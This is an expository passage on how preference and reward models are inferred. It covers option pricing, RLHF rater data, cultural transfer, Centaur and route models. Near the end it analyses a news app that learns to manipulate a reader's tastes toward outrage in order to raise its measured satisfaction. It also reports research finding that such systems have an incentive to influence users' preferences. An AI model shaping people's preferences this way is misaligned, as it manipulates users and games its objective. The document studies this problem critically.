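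There are at least two other explanations for the improved fit. Trading costs fell and rules on borrowing eased, so traders might have closed the gaps through experience, without the formula. Or the formula may have been a good account of what options are worth once trading is cheap. MacKenzie and Millo's history makes it plausible that traders' use of the formula contributed, but with a single exchange we cannot say how much. We would need to compare that exchange with a market where trading became equally cheap but traders did not have the formula.

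The economist Nicolas Brisset dates the success that MacKenzie and Millo describe to 1973–1987. On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth. Since then, options that pay out after a steep fall in the market have cost more than the formula predicts from the variability in share prices that other options imply. An analyst who fitted the formula to prices from the early 1980s would have found an excellent fit, then made systematic errors after the crash.

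The change may have occurred because traders came to think crashes more likely, or because the crash made people willing to pay more to avoid the same risk. The second would be a change in preferences. The arrangement also proved less reliable than the formula assumes, because traders couldn't adjust their holdings fast enough while prices were collapsing. In the example, if the share had dropped to 60 euros, the option would have been worth nothing and the copy would have left a debt of 20 euros. A trader who had sold the option and bought the copy, supposedly without risk, would have lost 20 euros. Traders who know this will charge extra for the risk, even if their tastes and their estimates of the odds haven't changed.

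The use of option theory may have contributed to the crash. MacKenzie (2006), in *An engine, not a camera*, examines the role of portfolio insurance, which applied the theory to protect investments and required investors to sell as prices fell. If their selling deepened the fall, use of the theory helped to end the conditions under which it had worked.

Option prices alone don't show how much of the change came from beliefs, preferences or the failure of hedging. As long as copying an option was cheap and safe, traders' attitudes to risk hardly affected its price, so the close fit before 1987 revealed almost nothing about those attitudes. They began to matter when copying became risky, but nobody could have worked out the size of their effect from the earlier prices.

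## Preference models trained by machine learning

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on the choices of people paid to compare answers. This work has its own rules, incentives and roles, so a model fitted to these choices may describe what people want from a chatbot or only how they rate answers on the job.

### From judgements to scores

A language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its answers aren't necessarily helpful, so developers usually add a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same question, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

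*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes an example from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The user preferred the second answer.

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the first answer at 0.3 and the second, which the user chose, at 1.2. By the logit formula, the difference of 0.9 gives that choice a probability of 71 per cent. Developers adjust the model to minimise the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability it gives to each choice that people made. Here −ln(0.71) is 0.34. If the user had chosen the first answer, the figure would have been 1.24, and training would have changed the scores more.

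The preferred answer was correct, longer and more cautious, and we can't tell from one choice which of these mattered. Comparisons between other answers can help separate accuracy from length. But if every rater works under the same instructions, more comparisons won't separate what raters like from what the job requires.

### Rating as a job

How a company recruits raters affects the scores. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected raters who agreed with one another 76 per cent of the time when it was training GPT-3, while researchers at Anthropic observed only 63 per cent agreement among theirs. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants like short answers and 30 per cent like long ones. If a company hires only people who agree with the majority, its reward model will favour short answers as if everybody liked them.

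The format of the question also affects the inferred preferences. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* contrasts a five-point scale that allows ties with an eight-point scale that doesn't, which was used for early versions of the chatbot Claude. Suppose half of raters prefer answer A, a tenth prefer B and the rest have no opinion. If the developers allow ties and discard them, A wins five to one and its score is ln(5), or 1.6, higher than B's. If they forbid ties and the undecided raters choose at random, A wins 70 to 30 and the gap is 0.85.

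Some feedback formats also record less about people's preferences than others. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares PRISM, where people score every answer from 1 to 100, with a dataset where they only pick the best of four. If four answers get different scores, the scores show which answer is preferred in all six possible pairs, while picking the best answer shows this for only three.

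OpenAI published the instructions it gave raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They contain pages of guidance on how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert says companies don't normally release such documents.

Suppose raters privately prefer confident answers by 0.5 on the scale of the logit formula, so 62 per cent of them would choose a confident answer over a cautious one when off duty. The company gives them a guideline to prefer caution and checks their work, which adds 1.4 to the cautious answer. The cautious answer now has an advantage of 0.9, so 71 per cent of judgements favour it. The reward model fits these judgements perfectly, but it has mostly learned the guideline, so it would wrongly predict the same people's choices at home, where only 38 per cent would choose the cautious answer.

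Whether it is a fault for ratings to reflect the developers' guideline depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' judgements to cases they have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or decide how the system should behave, with the authority of a representative group of the public. A rater whose answers reflect the guideline does the first job well but the other two badly, because the developers learn what they told her instead of what she or the public thinks. Coyne recommends dividing ratings into separate questions and choosing the role that suits each.

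People may also rate differently because they know they are teaching a machine. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach a learning system the norms they thought it should have.

### Changing the job at random

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested directly whether the conditions of the job alter people's judgements. Participants learned how to score points in a simple delivery game, then compared pairs of short routes. There are at least two sensible ways to compare routes, by the score so far or by the quality of play. If each move loses a point and a coin gains one, a vehicle that picks up a coin is on −2 after three moves, and one that drives straight towards the goal is on −3. The first route has the higher score,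 but the second is better play because the detour for the coin left the first vehicle three moves further from the goal.

In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to see each route's score so far, how far it fell short of the best possible play, or neither number. They analysed judgements from 124 participants, which moved towards whichever number people saw, even though nobody told them to use it. In another experiment, with ten people in each group, training people to apply one of the two standards had a similar effect.

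All the groups learned the same scoring rules, so they had the same aim, and only the conditions of the job differed. This is good evidence that an interface or a training course can change what a reward model learns without changing what people want. (It comes from a game with known aims, though, and does not tell us how large the effect is for ratings of chatbot answers.)

The training carried over only partly to a second game. People who had learned to compare scores continued to do so, but those who had learned to compare routes with the best possible play used that standard in the new game no more than untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder standard had tired them out.

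### Ratings without a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether raters have preferences about many of these answers at all. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had scored both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 pairs (20 per cent). One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

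Such large variation in the scores for a greeting is unlikely to reflect a change in anybody's values. The interface required a score, so the person gave one. Some of the variation could also arise because PRISM users score several answers to the same prompt, and a greeting may look worse beside a better one.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, 17 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

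Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such errors don't cancel out across many raters, as random errors largely would. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

But part of this gap may have a simpler cause. Someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will tend to look consistent even if everyone makes the same random errors. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

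### Other raters and other countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose reward model on PRISM users in seven countries. For each pair of answers, the model had to predict which one the user had scored higher, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers then trained a copy of the model further on some of each country's users and tested it on others.

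| Country | General model | After training on the country's own users |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% |

The general model did little better than guessing in Mexico, and training it on Mexican users helped a lot. On average, though, its error was only about 1.09 times that of the retrained versions. Andrews and colleagues call this ratio transfer deterioration. It is near 1 partly because both versions predict poorly.

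We can't attribute the improvement to national tastes alone. A model trained on Mexican users of PRISM learns about Mexicans, but also about PRISM, including its controversial topics and its scale from 1 to 100. To separate the two, we could train the model on PRISM users from Canada and test it on those from Mexico. Any remaining improvement would come from learning about PRISM, or about tastes that the two countries share.

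Oh and colleagues also trained versions only on the pairs where a country's users disagreed with the general model. These versions were right 47 per cent of the time. We would expect roughly this, because a model that learned to reverse every prediction of the general model would be right about 41 per cent of the time. Much of what the general model had learned applied in the seven countries, and these versions lost it.

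Another approach predicts a person's judgements from broader features, such as her values, her personality and the norms of her culture. *PALMs* (2026) uses a language model to reason from such features, without training on this task, and reports better predictions than rival methods in all five countries it covers. In Brazil its predictions were right 68.7 per cent of the time, against 59.3 per cent for a rival method. This gives some support to the intermediate claim that broad values transfer better than particular judgements, although the language model may also have drawn on what it had already learned about Brazilians.

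In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven older reward models on survey questions, a task they were not built for. Elle had the models score every possible answer, then converted the scores into percentages to compare with those of real respondents. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with PRISM users ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The respondents were the same each time, so the differences must come from how developers built the models. However, the models mostly matched the same social groups best. This could be because their raters had similar views or because the underlying language models had learned from similar texts.

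Lambert asks whether judgements made at work carry over to the people who use the product. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) hints that they may not. It compares ratings from research projects with votes on public "arena" websites, where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. The research ratings favoured polite and less harmful answers, but the arena votes mostly did not. Arena visitors also ask different questions, however, so the gap doesn't show that the same people would judge the same answers differently as users.

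### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a model meant to predict choices across psychology as a whole. Binz and colleagues trained an existing language model on written records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Each record begins with the instructions, followed by a participant's choices and their results. Centaur predicts what the participant will choose next.

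Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted the behaviour of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did. They also report that its predictions held up when they changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, when they added a third option to a two-option task, and when they used logical reasoning problems, a kind of task absent from the training data.

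In the spaceship task, a person picks one of two ships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then looks for treasure there. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical re-examination, reports that Centaur's average error on this task was 0.51, measured as −ln(P), which developers also use for reward models. Guessing between two options would give 0.69. Centaur therefore assigned people's actual choices a probability of about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

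Some people in this task repeat whatever last brought them treasure, while others work out which ship is likely to reach the better planet. When Centaur generated every choice itself, it reproduced this mixture of strategies. But the critics point out that it has no explicit mechanism for working out where the ships lead.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. Centaur would probably do well on any data with enough statistical regularity, including data unrelated to human thought, so its success doesn't explain how people think. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that such a model covers all domains, and describes a Centaur experiment as only a sequence of pieces of text.

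A forecaster may not mind how Centaur works if its predictions are right, but the objection matters once the rules change. As with Haavelmo's throttle, we can't say under which changes the predictions would still hold unless we can explain what produces them.

None of Centaur's three tests involved a new institution. The story, the options and the type of problem changed, but in every case a volunteer was following a researcher's instructions. Aguiar's study of price lists had the same limit. To test Centaur on a new institution, we could give it a written record of what people did before a fine or toll was introduced and have it predict what they did afterwards. The case would have to be unpublished, since a language model's training data may well include accounts of the day-care centres in Haifa.

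### A toll on Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues trained the Google Maps route model on real journeys. Rawat and Rust report that it has 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. If a city with free roads introduced tolls, could the model predict which routes drivers would take?

To predict how drivers would respond to a new toll, a model of their route choices would need an estimate of how much they dislike paying, and money is not among the features that Barnes and colleagues name. If every recorded trip in the city was free, the city's data could not provide that estimate, however many trips it included. An analyst could take the estimate from a city that already has tolls, but only by assuming that drivers in both cities view tolls the same way.

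The analyst would also need to forecast the new travel times. The model predicts only the route of a trip that somebody has already decided to make, but after the toll, some people will take the train or stay at home. Those who still drive may be richer or in more of a hurry than drivers were before.

A further difficulty is that the app's suggestions influence the choices the model forecasts. In the commuter example, the motorway's advantage of 0.9 consisted of 0.4 for time saved and 0.5 for the app's suggestion, and a three-euro toll reduced that advantage by 0.9. If the app continues to suggest the motorway, 50 per cent of commuters will take it. If it suggests the town road instead, the motorway has a disadvantage of 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5, or −1, and only 27 per cent will. If the app bases its suggestions on the model's forecasts, a forecast that drivers will avoid the toll leads it to suggest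 another road. This helps make the forecast true, and the resulting trips seem to confirm that drivers dislike paying.

### Preferences or norms?

The difficulties so far concern how to measure preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems even if we could measure them well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

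1. People do not carry a complete ranking of options in their heads. They construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose.
2. The result depends on the context, and it changes over time.
3. A reward function fitted in one context therefore can't serve as the goal of an assistant that people use in many.
4. An AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, and everyone with a stake in the system should have a say in what those norms are.

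Someone who has just finished a business plan may prefer an assistant that praises it, but a norm for good advisers would require the assistant to point out that the plan loses money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh everything they care about on one scale.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. Lambert and colleagues add that the mathematics used in this work came from control engineering, where a reward is fixed by definition, but human preferences drift.

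One way to keep preferences as the target is to make them more detailed, so that they include the context. The person prefers praise on the evening she finishes the plan and criticism before she borrows money. This helps as long as the developers say in advance which contexts matter. Otherwise they can explain any change of mind by adding another context, as economists can by redescribing the options.

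Another reply is that a constructed preference can still be informative. If a rater prefers answer A in 75 per cent of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a random utility model can represent it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading, but they object that the model would represent a rater who has no opinion, or who reacts only to wording, the same way. They grant that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, which covers much of what developers ask them.

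The strongest reply seems to be that using norms doesn't avoid the measurement problem. To find out which norms people would accept for an assistant, somebody has to recruit participants, write the questions and combine the answers, and each step can distort the result, as it does with ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that a judgement about how advisers should behave differs from a momentary wish for praise, and may be more stable. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking people about the same norms twice in different words, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with harmful requests.

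Norms for a role are also specific to an institution by design. We expect different things of a tutor and a doctor, and these expectations may change when schools or hospitals do. A developer who follows Zhi-Xuan and colleagues no longer needs preferences that hold everywhere, but has to know which role the system has and revise the norms when the role changes.

### When a system changes what it measures

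Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep preferences in the model but let them change. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants, through practical goals and a person's sense of who she is, to abstract values. Each action an AI system takes can then affect both the world and the person's preferences, and designers have to consider both.

Preferences are harder to infer when the system learning them may also be changing them. Suppose a news app shows a reader one kind of story each day. She values a day of calm stories at 1 and a day of outrage at 0.5, but each day of outrage raises the value she puts on the next one by 0.1, until it reaches 1.5. Over 30 days, calm stories give her a total of 30 and outrage gives her 39.5. An app designed to maximise her satisfaction over the month will therefore show her outrage, although she liked it only half as much at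 the start.

A preference model fitted at the end of the month would show that she prefers outrage, and it would predict her choices well. That month's data would not show that the app had produced the preference. It is also not obvious which of her preferences should count. The month of outrage was worth 15 by her original values, half as much as the calm month, but it was the better month by her new values.

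Micah Carroll, one of Zhi-Xuan's co-authors, analysed this problem with other colleagues in 2024, using models in which a system's actions can change the reward function. They showed that a system designed as if preferences were fixed may have an incentive to influence them. Looking less far ahead can help. In the example, an app that considers only the next ten days will choose calm stories, which are worth 10, against 9.5 for outrage. But if the reader's tastes changed twice as fast, even that app would choose outrage. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for, and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

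People often welcome influence on their preferences, so banning all of it isn't an attractive answer. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. They propose that influence should leave people with values that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation, and endorsed on reflection. The last condition is difficult to apply, since a reader who has come to love outrage may sincerely endorse that preference.

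There is less evidence on how much AI systems change what people want, as opposed to what they do. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between particular pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall. The people may have become more cooperative or only met more cooperative partners.

The news company could show a randomly chosen group of readers calm stories for the month, then compare their tastes with those of the readers shown outrage stories. It could then show both groups the same stories for a while. If the outrage readers returned to their old tastes, the change was state-dependent, and a model fitted before the month began would be useful again. If they did not, the company would need a new model of them, partly because its own app had helped change their tastes.
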